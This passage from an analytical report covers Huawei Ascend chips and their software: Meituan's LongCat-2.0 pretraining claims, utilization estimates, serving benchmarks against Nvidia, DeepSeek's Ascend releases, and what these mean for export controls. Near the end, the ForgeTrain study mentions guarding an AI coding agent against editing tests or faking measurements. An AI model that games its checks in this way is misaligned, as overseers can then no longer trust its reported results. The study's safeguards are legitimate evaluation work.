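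"Full-parameter" means the team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. Many developers instead save memory by freezing the model and training a small add-on. In a common set-up, full training needs about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, their gradients and the running averages that the training algorithm keeps. For V4-Pro that is about 26 trillion bytes, which would fill the memory of about 200 Ascend 910Cs at 128 billion bytes each. The team also needed memory for the intermediate results of each step, and software that could split all of this across hundreds of chips and keep it consistent.

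But 1,000 chips are far too few to pretrain such a model in a reasonable time. V4-Pro has about 49 billion active parameters, and pretraining it on 35 trillion tokens would take about 17 months if the chips ran at 30 percent of their peak. At the same rate, post-training on 10 billion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, would take less than four hours. Reinforcement learning takes longer than this because the model also has to generate answers, but it would still take far less time than pretraining.

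The Shenzhen run therefore shows that Ascend chips can hold a model of this size in memory and update its weights, but not that a cluster can keep working through a long pretraining run, where R2 reportedly failed.

### Meituan's claim to have pretrained LongCat-2.0

The strongest evidence for full pretraining came on 30 June 2026, when Meituan released LongCat-2.0. According to Meituan's accompanying page, *LongCat-2.0*, the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, with about 48 billion active per token, and Meituan pretrained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, that takes 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as Beam's pretraining. Meituan says it did the entire run on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of tightly linked chips designed for AI.

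Meituan said it trained the model on 50,000 domestic chips but did not name the manufacturer, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. The manufacturer is probably Huawei, because Shen reports that Meituan used HCCL, Huawei's communication library, to make training more stable. The chip is usually identified as the Ascend 910C, but this is inferred from details such as memory per die, according to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*. xyzlabs also treats the 50,000 figure as unofficial, whereas Reuters attributes it to Meituan.

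Meituan reports that the run had no unrecoverable jumps in training error and no rollbacks, in which training goes wrong and has to restart from an earlier saved state. Hardware still failed, but 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that Meituan cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70 percent. Its engineers improved the handling of HCCL errors, automated recovery, and made it possible to add or remove machines during the run. Without the starting failure rate, we can't tell whether the cluster became as reliable as a good Nvidia cluster or only improved from a very bad start.

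Meituan also worked to detect silent numerical errors. Computers round numbers after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Many fast kernels let the order vary, so two correct runs of the same step may differ in their last digits. Meituan wrote kernels that always give the same result for the same input. Its engineers could then repeat a calculation, compare the results bit by bit, and treat any difference as a fault.

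All of this is Meituan's own account, and the company has an obvious interest in presenting the model as an example of Chinese self-reliance. At release, The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* noted that outsiders couldn't yet download the model and so had trouble verifying the claims. Meituan has since published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can test how good the model is, but no one can tell from the weights which chips produced them. To confirm that the run used no Nvidia hardware, an auditor would need the training logs or access to the cluster.

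LongCat-2.0 also trails the best American models of its time. Meituan reports that it scores 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA-diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it scores 88.9, compared with 94.3 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chips probably explain little of this gap, since data, model design and post-training all affect the scores.

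If Meituan's account is accurate, a customer of a Chinese chipmaker has pretrained a trillion-parameter model to completion without CUDA. The account's detail, the use of HCCL and the existence of a working model make the claim plausible. This is a single case, however, and Meituan has not said how much engineering time the training took.

### How efficiently did these runs use their chips?

Meituan has published no absolute MFU for LongCat-2.0. 杨 reports a 1.5-fold improvement without giving the starting value, and xyzlabs repeats a figure of "over 30%" from a Chinese article. The company's other numbers allow a rough check.

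杨 reports a steady throughput of more than 1 trillion tokens per day. At exactly 1 trillion, the cluster does 6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion operations per day, or 3.3 × 10¹⁸ per second. That is about 67 trillion useful operations per second for each of the 50,000 chips. A complete Ascend 910C peaks at 752 trillion, so the MFU would be about 9 percent. But software can treat the chip's two dies as separate processors, and if Meituan counted dies rather than complete chips, the MFU would be 18 percent.

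A second estimate, which doesn't require the number of chips, gives a similar result. Meituan writes on the model's page that pretraining took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means at least two million, each accelerator averaged no more than about 58 trillion useful operations per second over the whole run, including any downtime the company counted. That would be at most 16 percent of peak if an accelerator is a single die, or 8 percent if it is a complete chip.

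Neither result is close to 30 percent, but Huawei's paper has the same discrepancy. The dimensions of Pangu Ultra MoE imply about 39 billion active parameters. At 1.46 million tokens per second, each of the 6,000 processors did about 57 trillion operations per second by the usual formula. According to Blablová and Rahman, a 910B has about a third of an H100's performance, which gives it a peak of some 330 trillion operations per second. The processors therefore ran at 17 percent of their peak rather than 30. The most likely explanation is that Huawei also counted the arithmetic inside attention, which the formula leaves out. Huawei's team notes that the type of attention it chose increases the computational load.

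If Meituan's 30 percent figure is genuine, the company may have counted in a similar way, and it may also have used fewer than 50,000 chips at once. The table shows the results of the simple formula for all three models, on the assumption that LongCat-2.0 used the 910C.

| Run | Chip | Useful operations per second per chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam, while running | Nvidia B300 | 405 trillion | 18% |
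| Pangu Ultra MoE | Ascend 910B | 57 trillion | 17% |
| LongCat-2.0, if Meituan counted dies | One die of an Ascend 910C | 67 trillion | 18% |
| LongCat-2.0, if Meituan counted complete chips | Ascend 910C | 67 trillion | 9% |

On the more favourable reading, both Ascend runs used about the same share of their chips' peak performance as Reflection did with Nvidia's newest generation. Each Ascend processor still did only a sixth or a seventh as much useful work as a B300, because its peak is much lower. On the less favourable reading, Meituan got half of Reflection's utilization, and its software was still far behind.

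The peak rate used to calculate MFU also varies between sources. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026), a paper on training with Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 machines, uses about 353 trillion operations per second per chip, a figure derived from its training logs. Xue and colleagues give 378.9 trillion for each die of a 910C. A run with an MFU of 30 percent under the lower figure would have 28 percent under the higher one. *HyperParallel-FSDP* also counts attention only between each token and the ones before it, which gives half as many attention operations as counting every pair.

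### Does leaving Nvidia cost 50 percent?

One researcher estimated a 50 percent penalty for leaving Nvidia. The estimate comes from *China's top AI is still trained on Nvidia chips*, a South China Morning Post article of 10 August 2026. Observatorio Global, a publication of the Mexican university UDLAP, cites the article for the view that Nvidia remains the standard for training frontier models. Without context, the percentage could refer to the speed of each chip, the share of its peak performance that a laboratory can use, the cost of a finished model or the productivity of engineers during the move.

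*Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations per second per H100 when training DeepSeek-V3 on 1,024 chips. DeepSeek-V3 is close in size to Pangu Ultra MoE, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. At Huawei's reported MFU of 30 percent, a 910B does about 100 trillion operations per second, less than a third as many as the H100.

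Each 910B did 73 percent fewer operations per second than an H100, mostly because its peak is lower. The H100 ran at 37 percent of its 16-bit peak, and the 910B's utilization was only about a fifth lower. But the Nvidia run used 8-bit numbers, and the H100 reached just 19 percent of its 8-bit peak, a lower utilization than the 910B's. A 910C running at 30 percent of its peak would do about 226 trillion operations per second, 39 percent fewer than the H100.

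These comparisons are approximate because the Nvidia benchmark forced tokens to spread evenly among the experts, which a real training run can't rely on, and the two teams may have counted attention operations differently. A 910C would deliver half of the H100's 368 trillion operations per second at 24 percent MFU, which seems plausible for a capable team without Huawei's experience.

So a 50 percent penalty could be about right for the output of a 910C but far too high for the effect of software alone. Analysts need to know which of these it measures before using it to discount China's computing power. If it measures output per chip, applying it to a count in H100-equivalents would count the hardware gap twice, as with the 60 percent figure. If it measures engineers' lost time, it should shrink as they gain experience.

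### Qwen and DeepSeek V5

In late November 2026, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, confirmed that the company was training its next Qwen models on chips it had designed itself, according to HeadTopics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*, a summary of a newspaper report. Wu didn't specify the size of the models or the number of chips, and "training" could mean pretraining, post-training or both. If Alibaba is pretraining on its own chips, China would have an alternative to CUDA that doesn't depend on Huawei or CANN. Chinese developers would also be divided between two software stacks, each with fewer users to find its bugs.

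DeepSeek's V5 would be a more direct test of CANN, since the company reportedly tried Ascend for R2 and then went back to Nvidia. On 3 November 2026, the Shanghai newspaper STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek planned to pretrain V5 on Ascend. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V5预训练计划采用华为昇腾芯片* (2026) attributes this to several people in the supply chain. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) adds that DeepSeek had already adapted some of its software to Chinese processors. A day later, Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, wrote that DeepSeek planned to use the Ascend 950 as the core hardware and that full training was likely in 2027.

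About two weeks later, the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek "has been training" V5 on Ascend chips, citing people familiar with the matter. The reports can both be right, because a laboratory usually trains smaller versions of a model and tests the cluster before a large pretraining run, and a source might reasonably call that work training. DeepSeek could also have started early. According to a later newspaper report, summarized by HeadTopics, DeepSeek is also training its next flagship on Huawei chips, but the report doesn't give enough detail to settle the question.

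From mid-November, DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read because it was moving computing power to training, according to the Journal's report in the Hindustan Times. This is circumstantial evidence of training on Ascends, since DeepSeek had used them mainly for inference and some of the chips it reassigned may have been Ascends. But DeepSeek also owns Nvidia chips, and the report doesn't link the reassignment with V5.

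The Journal's sources said that if DeepSeek succeeded in training V5 "mainly" on Huawei hardware, it would prove that Chinese chips can handle large-scale frontier training. "Mainly" leaves room for Nvidia chips in part of the run, possibly the part that Ascend handles worst. DeepSeek didn't respond to the newspaper's questions, and by late November 2026 there was no public evidence that it had completed a full pretraining run for a flagship model on Ascend.

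## How well Chinese chips serve large models

DeepSeek reportedly gave up on training R2 with Huawei's Ascend chips, but it kept using them to serve its models. By December 2026, it said that Huawei's newest chips were handling substantial traffic for V4.1 Flash, one of its current models.

Serving is easier than training, partly because a serving system only runs the model forwards, so it needs no kernels for working backwards through the layers or updating parameters. The finished model doesn't change, so engineers can keep tuning the same kernels. Small numerical errors also do less harm, because they affect one answer, whereas in training they can end up in the parameters. In *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) converted DeepSeek's R1 to 8-bit integers to suit the Ascend 910C. The converted model scored no more than a point below DeepSeek's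 own service on any of 16 benchmarks.

Hardware failures also disrupt serving less than training. A failed chip interrupts a whole training run, but a serving system can send the affected requests to another machine.

This advantage shrinks when hundreds of chips share one model, because a single failure can stop them all. Huawei Cloud's serving team describes how it dealt with this in *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025). At first, one failed chip forced a whole group of servers to restart. The team later changed the system so that parts of the group could restart separately and the group could continue with fewer chips. After a brief network fault, the chips now repeat the last step, which loses about a tenth of a second.

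### Prefill and decode

Serving a request has two stages. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for each token in the KV cache. In decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the cache each time. Arithmetic speed usually limits prefill, while memory bandwidth usually limits decode.

DeepSeek's V4-Flash shows why. According to NVIDIA, it has 284 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. This example assumes that each parameter takes one byte and that a single Ascend 950 can hold the whole model, though in reality several chips would share it. The chip can perform at most about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its memory bandwidth is 1.6 trillion bytes per second in the 950PR and 4 trillion in the 950DT.

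For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, prefill requires 2 × 13 billion × 10,000 operations, or 260 trillion. At peak speed, this takes 0.26 seconds. Reading every parameter once takes 0.18 seconds on the 950PR and 0.07 on the 950DT. The chip can read and calculate at the same time, so the 950PR's slower memory does not delay prefill in this example.

In decode, by contrast, the chip spends far more time reading memory than computing. Writing one token for one user takes 26 billion operations, which the chip can do in 0.03 milliseconds. But it must also read 13 billion bytes, which takes 8.1 milliseconds on the 950PR and 3.3 on the 950DT. The 950PR could therefore write at most 123 tokens per second for this user, and the 950DT at most 308. When the chip serves many users at once, it can read the parameters once for all of them, but it must still read a separate KV cache for each user.

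Huawei built its two chips around this difference, the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode. Epoch AI concludes that Huawei gave the 950PR slower but more plentiful memory because HBM was scarce, and saved its HBM for the 950DT. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 production is 750,000 of the 950PR and 320,000 of the 950DT, or more than twice as many chips for prefill as for decode. Huawei Cloud already divided the work similarly in 2025, running prefill on both the 910B and the 910C but decode only on the 910C, which had faster links.

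Performance can also differ between chips sold under the same name. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) identifies many variants of both 950 models, with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory. It attributes this to the small fraction of parts that meet the full specification.

### The CloudMatrix384 results

CloudMatrix384 links its 384 Ascend 910Cs so that any chip can access another's memory. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and SiliconFlow, served R1 on 256 of these chips, using 96 for prefill and 160 for decode. They compared their results with figures other teams had published for Nvidia's H100 and H800, a version of the H100 made for China with slower links.

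| System | Prefill, tokens/s per chip | Decode, tokens/s per chip | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, CloudMatrix384 | 5,655 | 1,943 | 49.4 ms |
| H100, SGLang | 6,288 | 2,172 | about 55.6 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's blog | 4,026 | 1,850 | about 50 ms |
| H800, DeepSeek's test profile | 7,839 | 2,325 | about 50.2 ms |

The 910C produced about 90 percent as many tokens per second as the H100 in both stages. Zuo and colleagues also project a prefill rate of 6,688, assuming a perfectly even load on the experts.

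The claim that CloudMatrix384 beats the H100 depends on a different measure, tokens per second divided by the chip's peak arithmetic rate. On that measure, the 910C leads by 17 percent in decode. But decode depends more on memory bandwidth than on arithmetic, and the 910C has nearly as much bandwidth as the H100. Per unit of bandwidth, the 910C's decode output is about 6 percent lower than the H100's, so the gap is small on either measure.

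These rates also depend on how fast each user receives the answer. At 49.4 milliseconds per token, a user gets about 20 tokens per second, and each chip handles 96 requests at once. When Zuo and colleagues set a limit of 15 milliseconds per token, each chip could handle only 8 requests at once, and its output fell to 538 tokens per second.

Huawei Cloud's team later reported 2,400 tokens per second per 910C at about 50 milliseconds. Part of the increase comes from multi-token prediction, in which a small add-on to the model guesses the next token and the full model checks it. The guess was right about 90 percent of the time in this test, whereas Zuo and colleagues had assumed 70 percent. At 70 percent, the newer system would have produced about 2,150 tokens per second. Every prompt in the test was also 2,000 tokens long, and the system read them all before it began writing. On a more realistic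 workload, with prompts averaging 13,000 tokens, the team measured 0.9 seconds to the first token and 34.8 milliseconds for each later token, but did not report throughput.

Output per chip doesn't account for electricity use. CloudMatrix384 draws about 559 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as Nvidia's comparable GB200 system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Ascend AI chip ecosystem scales up as China pushes for semiconductor*.

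### DeepSeek V4 on the Ascend 950

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said throughput would be a problem until the second half of the year, when it expected Ascend 950 systems, according to the South China Morning Post. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that on 1 December the company published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on these chips, along with figures from two hours of its own traffic.

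The average prompt had about 98,000 tokens. Half of all requests received their first token within 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second. Each card generates many answers at once, so its total output is higher than that.

The system could respond to such a long prompt within 277 milliseconds because most of the prompt was already cached. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports a cache hit rate of 97.2 percent, so on average only about 2,750 tokens of each prompt were new. Each card prefilled new tokens at 26,030 per second, so one card would need 3.8 seconds to process an average prompt without the cache. 凤凰网 also reports 929,600 tokens per second, but that figure includes cached tokens, which the chip did not process.

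The model's design helps too. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters but needs 890 bytes of memory per token, down from 3,514 in the previous Flash model, according to NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture*. With a smaller cache, the chip reads less data during decode, which suits chips with limited bandwidth but also speeds up the model on Nvidia chips.

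DeepSeek also serves the same model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so we can compare two systems tuned by the same company. The decode, waiting time and revenue figures below come from a Deutsche Bank report relayed in 聯合新聞網's *陸國產算力帶動 德銀估：DeepSeek在華為昇騰上毛利率達80%*. Blackwell's prefill rate and memory bandwidth come from TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*. The arithmetic peak is for a B200.

| Per card | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Blackwell | 950DT as a share of Blackwell |
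|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations/s | about 1,000 trillion | about 4,500 trillion | 23% |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 trillion bytes/s | 8 trillion bytes/s | 50% |
| Prefill, new tokens/s | 26,030 | 77,740 | 33% |
| Decode, tokens/s | – | – | about 42% |
| Typical wait for first token | 277 ms | 205 ms | – |
| Revenue per hour | $17.60 | $47.50 | 37% |

The 950DT's share in prefill is higher than its share of peak arithmetic, and its share in decode is only a little lower than its share of memory bandwidth. If the figures are right, most of the remaining gap comes from the chip, so better CANN kernels would close little of it. But the two groups of machines may have served different traffic. TecnoAndroid puts the 950DT's decode output at about 30 percent of a GB200's when both generate text at the same speed for each user. If so, better software could close more of the gap.

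Outsiders can now test the code if they have Ascend 950s and version 9.3 of CANN. The release doesn't include the cache system, staged deployment or load balancing that an online service needs, according to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, so they will have to build those parts themselves. Without a good cache, their users could wait much longer for the first token.

### Do the new chips beat Nvidia's H20?

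In a report of 8 May 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that the Ascend 950 and Cambricon's Siyuan 690 generate 50 to 150 percent more tokens per second than Nvidia's H20, according to The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs*. This is an analyst's figure, and it compares the Chinese chips with a chip that Nvidia deliberately weakened.

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the export limits. It has only about 15 percent of the H100's peak 16-bit arithmetic rate, but its memory bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes per second is higher than the H100's. An Ascend 950 has about 3.5 times the H20's peak 8-bit rate, so it should be far faster in prefill. In decode for a few users, a 950DT should roughly match the H20, and a 950PR should reach only about 40 percent of the H20's speed. A test could produce almost any result in Morgan Stanley's range, or outside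 it, depending on the mix of prefill and decode. Nobody can tell how much CANN contributed without knowing the model, the prompt length and the number of users.

Software also improves the H20's own performance. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes how SGLang's developers tuned a server of H20s for V4-Pro and got 271 tokens per second for a single user, compared with 383.7 reported for B300s. The B300s were only 1.42 times as fast, although a B300 has about 15 times the H20's peak 16-bit arithmetic throughput.

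The 950PR beats Nvidia's H20. But it trails the more capable H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, according to a Reuters report carried by 莊 in *DeepSeek V4引爆華為昇騰950搶單潮！騰訊、阿里、字節跳動卡位 中國AI晶片突圍加速*.

### What happened when an outside team tried it

Huawei and DeepSeek have large engineering teams and direct access to the people who write CANN. Yu, who works at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had only one machine with 16 Ascend 910 processors and the public version of the software, vLLM-Ascend. In a July 2026 study, he recorded what went wrong in two jobs. In one, V4-Flash graded answers from twenty language models, with tens of thousands of prompts for each. In the other, a version of V4-Flash that can also read images answered questions from two standard benchmarks.

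Yu sorts the faults into eight classes. The twelve patches mentioned earlier fixed problems that mostly arose when he combined features. The software could split each layer across at most eight processors, so he had to divide the image model's layers into two groups to use all 16. At the boundary between the groups, the software merged data that should have stayed separate, which corrupted the output without causing a crash. Other errors appeared only when real requests arrived, after start-up had seemed normal.

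Under sustained load, kernels sometimes requested nonexistent memory addresses, which brought the service down. Yu ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary. He also found that the grading job's total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

Yu traces nearly all of this to software: the serving plugin, the operator library, the compiler and the scheduler. This is less certain for the memory faults, because he never isolated their cause. Hardware contributed to the image model's trouble, since the model's 540 billion bytes would not fit on eight processors with 64 billion bytes each, but a bug caused the corruption.

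A later test suggests that the chips themselves didn't cause the limit of four streams. Alauda, a Chinese cloud-software company, ran the same 8-bit model on 16 Ascend 910B3s, divided in the same way. Its *DeepSeek-V4-Flash (W8A8)* reports no errors with 8, 16 or 32 simultaneous requests. However, Alauda was testing its own product, and its requests may not be equivalent to Yu's streams. The instructions in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Flash* also turn on a feature for dividing work that Yu had to disable for the image model, but they cover only the text model, so the conflict with images may remain.

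Yu acknowledges the study's clear limits. He used one machine and one line of software releases, chose jobs that strained the least-tested features, and ran no controlled benchmark. He also didn't run the same jobs on Nvidia hardware for comparison, and new models cause trouble there too.

Three months later, Shan and Patel called Huawei's ecosystem "already mature and well developed", partly because of kernels that DeepSeek had just released for Ascend. Their judgement fits DeepSeek's results, but Yu's experience is better evidence of what an ordinary team faced in mid-2026. For example, Huawei Cloud routinely sends a whole decode step to the chip as one precompiled unit, which saves time between kernels. When Yu turned on a similar feature in the public software, he got a warning that it was experimental and might make the service hang. DeepSeek's release could narrow this gap, since other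 teams can now copy code that has already handled real traffic.

### Why serving matters for the export controls

Serving capacity determines how many people and AI agents can use a model at once. By Zuo and colleagues' figures, 10,000 Ascend 910Cs used only for decode could generate 960,000 answers at a time at 20 tokens per second each, but only 80,000 at 67 tokens per second. An agent may have to write many thousands of tokens to finish a task, so it benefits more from the faster speed. A laboratory short of serving chips has to turn users away, slow its answers down or offer a smaller model.

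Reinforcement learning also requires serving, because the model has to generate many answers during training. Ascend chips can generate them while Nvidia chips compute the parameter updates, so a laboratory can use Ascend in post-training without running the training algorithm on it. The laboratory then has to keep copying the new parameters to the Ascend chips. It also has to check that both systems assign nearly the same probabilities to the same text, because differences can make the training unstable.

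The largest effect on leverage may come from the Nvidia chips that domestic serving releases. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 H100s and uses half for serving and half for training. It then buys 4,000 Ascend 910Cs and uses them to serve its models. At 90 percent of an H100's serving output, they replace 3,600 H100s:

H100s available for training = 5,000 + 4,000 × 0.9 = 8,600

Training capacity rises by 72 percent, even though the laboratory has bought no new Nvidia chips and still can't train on Ascend. If poor software halved the 910C's serving output, the purchase would free only 1,800 H100s, and training capacity would rise by 36 percent.

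The laboratory could instead try to train on the 910Cs. At Huawei's reported MFU of 30 percent, each would do about 61 percent as much training work as an H100, so all 4,000 would add the equivalent of 2,440 H100s. Using them for serving adds 3,600 and lets the laboratory keep its training code on CUDA. Chinese chips can therefore weaken the controls on training before any laboratory trains a frontier model on them.

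Once all serving has moved to Ascend chips, adding more of them frees no more Nvidia chips for training, so training capacity in this example can at most double. A laboratory with few Nvidia chips would gain little. The type of Nvidia chip also matters, because 1,000 freed H20s would add only about as much peak arithmetic for training as 150 H100s. If the laboratory's users or agents multiply, serving them may take up the new Ascend chips, and the Nvidia chips would still be needed for serving.

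## How fast the software is improving, and whether the controls speed it up

In late September 2025, DeepSeek released its V3.2-Exp model with code for Ascend chips ready on the first day, Tom's Hardware reported. A year later, DeepSeek published Ascend versions of the basic libraries behind its models, and two months after that it published the code it uses to serve the models. Progress was slower for ordinary users, and Yu was still patching the public serving software in July 2026.

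DeepSeek could move this fast partly because a leading laboratory needs far less software than all of CUDA. It also couldn't buy enough Nvidia chips, so it had a strong reason to make Huawei's chips work. That incentive is the basis of a common argument against export controls, which is that the United States speeds up the development of replacements by denying Chinese laboratories American chips.

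### Why a laboratory needs only a few kernels

CUDA has to work for everyone who buys an Nvidia chip, but a frontier laboratory mostly runs its own few models, which spend most of their time on a few operations. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) profiled a training step of a small language model on H100s. Matrix multiplication took 55.9 percent of the computing time and the core of the attention operation took 16.6 percent. Most of the rest went to simple element-by-element work, such as rescaling numbers between layers.

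If engineers double the speed of matrix multiplication and attention and change nothing else, a training step takes 0.275 + 0.725 ÷ 2, or about 0.64, of its former time, so training runs 1.57 times as fast. These shares leave out communication between chips, which takes more time in a large mixture-of-experts model. A laboratory like DeepSeek therefore also needs good code for sending tokens to experts.

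The cost of writing kernels doesn't depend on how many chips run them. If ten engineers spend a year making training 10 percent faster, a lab with 50,000 chips gains the equivalent of 5,000 more. A company with 64 chips gains about six, which would be cheaper to buy. This is why DeepSeek can get good results from Ascend chips while an ordinary team struggles with the same hardware.

### DeepSeek and Huawei's release of 30 September 2026

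On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek published a set of Ascend components that match the ones it had already released for Nvidia chips, according to DoNews' *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (2026). Huawei's engineers helped develop the Ascend components.

| Component | What it does | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| DeepGEMM-Ascend | Multiplies matrices in 16-, 8- and 4-bit formats | A new library |
| DeepEP-Ascend | Sends tokens to experts on other chips and combines the results | A new library |
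| TileLang | Lets programmers write kernels in a high-level language | Native support for the Ascend 950 |
| FlashMLA | Computes sparse attention for long texts | Ascend support |
| TileKernels | Handles element-by-element calculations and memory operations | Ascend support |
| DeepSelect | Filters data quickly | Ascend support |

TileLang probably matters most for the pace of future work. Programmers writing in Ascend C have to manage the chip's queues and barriers by hand. In TileLang, they describe the calculation tile by tile, and the compiler generates the code, schedules the work and adds the synchronization, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools*. DeepSeek wrote most of the kernels for training its V4 models in TileLang, and it says every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. It didn't say how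 much of that code its engineers had to rewrite.

TileLang itself wasn't new. TechRadar's *Huawei and DeepSeek release open source AI tools* traces it to January 2025 and notes that a separate project had offered Ascend adapters since September 2025. The language makes Chinese developers less dependent on CUDA, but it also still supports Nvidia chips, so a laboratory that writes its kernels in it can move to Ascend more easily and can also move back.

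The two new libraries also make switching easier. DeepGEMM-Ascend has the same Python package name and almost the same interface as the CUDA version, so code that calls it needs few changes. But it runs only on the Ascend 950 series with a recent version of CANN. DeepEP-Ascend also requires 950s, and they must be connected by Huawei's UBMEM. A laboratory that has only older 910Bs or 910Cs can't use either library.

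DeepSeek claims the components come close to the hardware's limits. Mynavi News' *DeepSeek、Huawei Ascend向けAI基盤をオープンソース化。NVIDIA CUDA依存低減へ* (2026) reports that, under some conditions, 16-bit matrix multiplication on an Ascend 950DT reached 99.8 percent of the chip's theoretical peak. He and colleagues measured Nvidia's own library at 66 to 82 percent of an H100's peak, depending on matrix size.

This doesn't mean that CANN is now better than CUDA. An H100 lowers its clock speed under heavy load, so it can't sustain a peak calculated at full speed. If Huawei calculated the 950DT's peak at a speed the chip can hold, a ratio near 100 percent would be much easier to reach. The figure also covers only one operation, and TechRadar reports that the published benchmarks ran on a proof-of-concept kit that isn't publicly available. The figure does suggest that matrix multiplication on the 950DT has little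 room left to improve, so further gains would mostly have to come from communication, attention and the many smaller operations.

Few outside developers seem to be following the work. On GitHub, the site where DeepSeek shares its code, users can "star" a project to bookmark it or "fork" it to make their own copy. When TechRadar checked, DeepGEMM-Ascend had 515 stars and 39 forks, while the original CUDA version had 8,522 stars and 1,359 forks. DeepEP-Ascend had 224 stars, compared with more than 10,200 for the original. The originals had been public for much longer, and hardly anyone outside China can get an Ascend 950, so some gap was inevitable.

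The low numbers matter little for frontier training, because the few laboratories that do it employ their own kernel engineers. They matter more for how hard it is to switch, because DeepSeek's engineers will mostly find the bugs that affect DeepSeek's models, and a hospital or small start-up will still have to find the bugs that affect its own.

### Making CANN feel like CUDA

Huawei has also tried to attract programmers who already know CUDA. In *Huawei's Ascend 950PR AI Chip Just Won Over Chinese Customers*, Zuhair describes CANN Next, an upgrade that lets programmers write kernels in CUDA's style. They write the steps for one thread and launch many copies of that thread in blocks, and the chip runs the threads in small groups called warps.

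CANN Next mainly shortens engineers' training, because someone who already thinks in threads and warps no longer has to learn a different model of the machine before writing useful code. It doesn't translate existing CUDA programs automatically, and a kernel that is fast on an H100 may need retuning because thread counts and block sizes have to suit Huawei's chips.

This already seems to affect purchases. In a Reuters report that Zuhair quotes, people familiar with Chinese technology companies' plans said the firms intended to use the 950PR more widely than earlier chips, partly because it was more compatible with CUDA. ByteDance and Alibaba reportedly planned to order it, but both had trouble getting Nvidia chips, so they might have wanted it anyway.

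Other projects copy interfaces that developers already use. Triton-Ascend's *快速入门* explains how to run kernels written in Triton, an open-source language popular on Nvidia chips, on Huawei's older A2 and A3 products. vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* list full support for DeepSeek V4 on the Ascend 950 in the public serving software. The *DeepGEMM Compatibility Wrapper* from Moore Threads, another Chinese chipmaker, lets code written for DeepGEMM run on the company's processors with few changes. If enough vendors support the same few interfaces, each can write its own kernels underneath, and developers won't need to know much about those kernels.

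Some of the more basic work makes the software easier to install. Huawei's *CANN 9.0.0 Release Notes* list installation through pip and apt-get, two standard tools for downloading software, as new features, and describe a package that installs the driver and toolkit together. These changes don't make kernels faster, but a team that has lost days to mismatched versions may value them more than a few points of MFU.

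### AI systems that write training code

AI systems that write good low-level code could make CUDA's large stock of code less valuable, because a laboratory could use them to generate the code it needs for one model on one chip.

He and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, tested this with complete training frameworks. Their system, ForgeTrain, gives an AI coding agent an empty repository and a trusted framework to imitate. The agent must first match the trusted framework's results down to the last bit of every number checked. It may then reorganize the calculation for speed, as long as the model still learns equally well. The agent can't edit the tests, and a second agent checks its work for faked measurements and other cheating.

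The tests on Ascend 910 chips used two small models. The trusted framework was Huawei's MindSpeed for the larger model and PyTorch for the smaller one.

| Model | Test | Chips | MFU with the trusted framework | MFU with AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Short runs | 2 | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| 1 billion parameters | Long run | 32 | 33.6% | 37.0% |
| 130 million parameters | Short runs | 2 | 23.0% | 30.6% |
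| 130 million parameters | Long run | 2 | 23.0% | 24.9% |

The gains were 15 and 33 percent in the short runs but 10 and 8 percent in the long ones. The long runs appear to have used code from separate attempts, so the difference may be due to the agent as much as to the length of the run.

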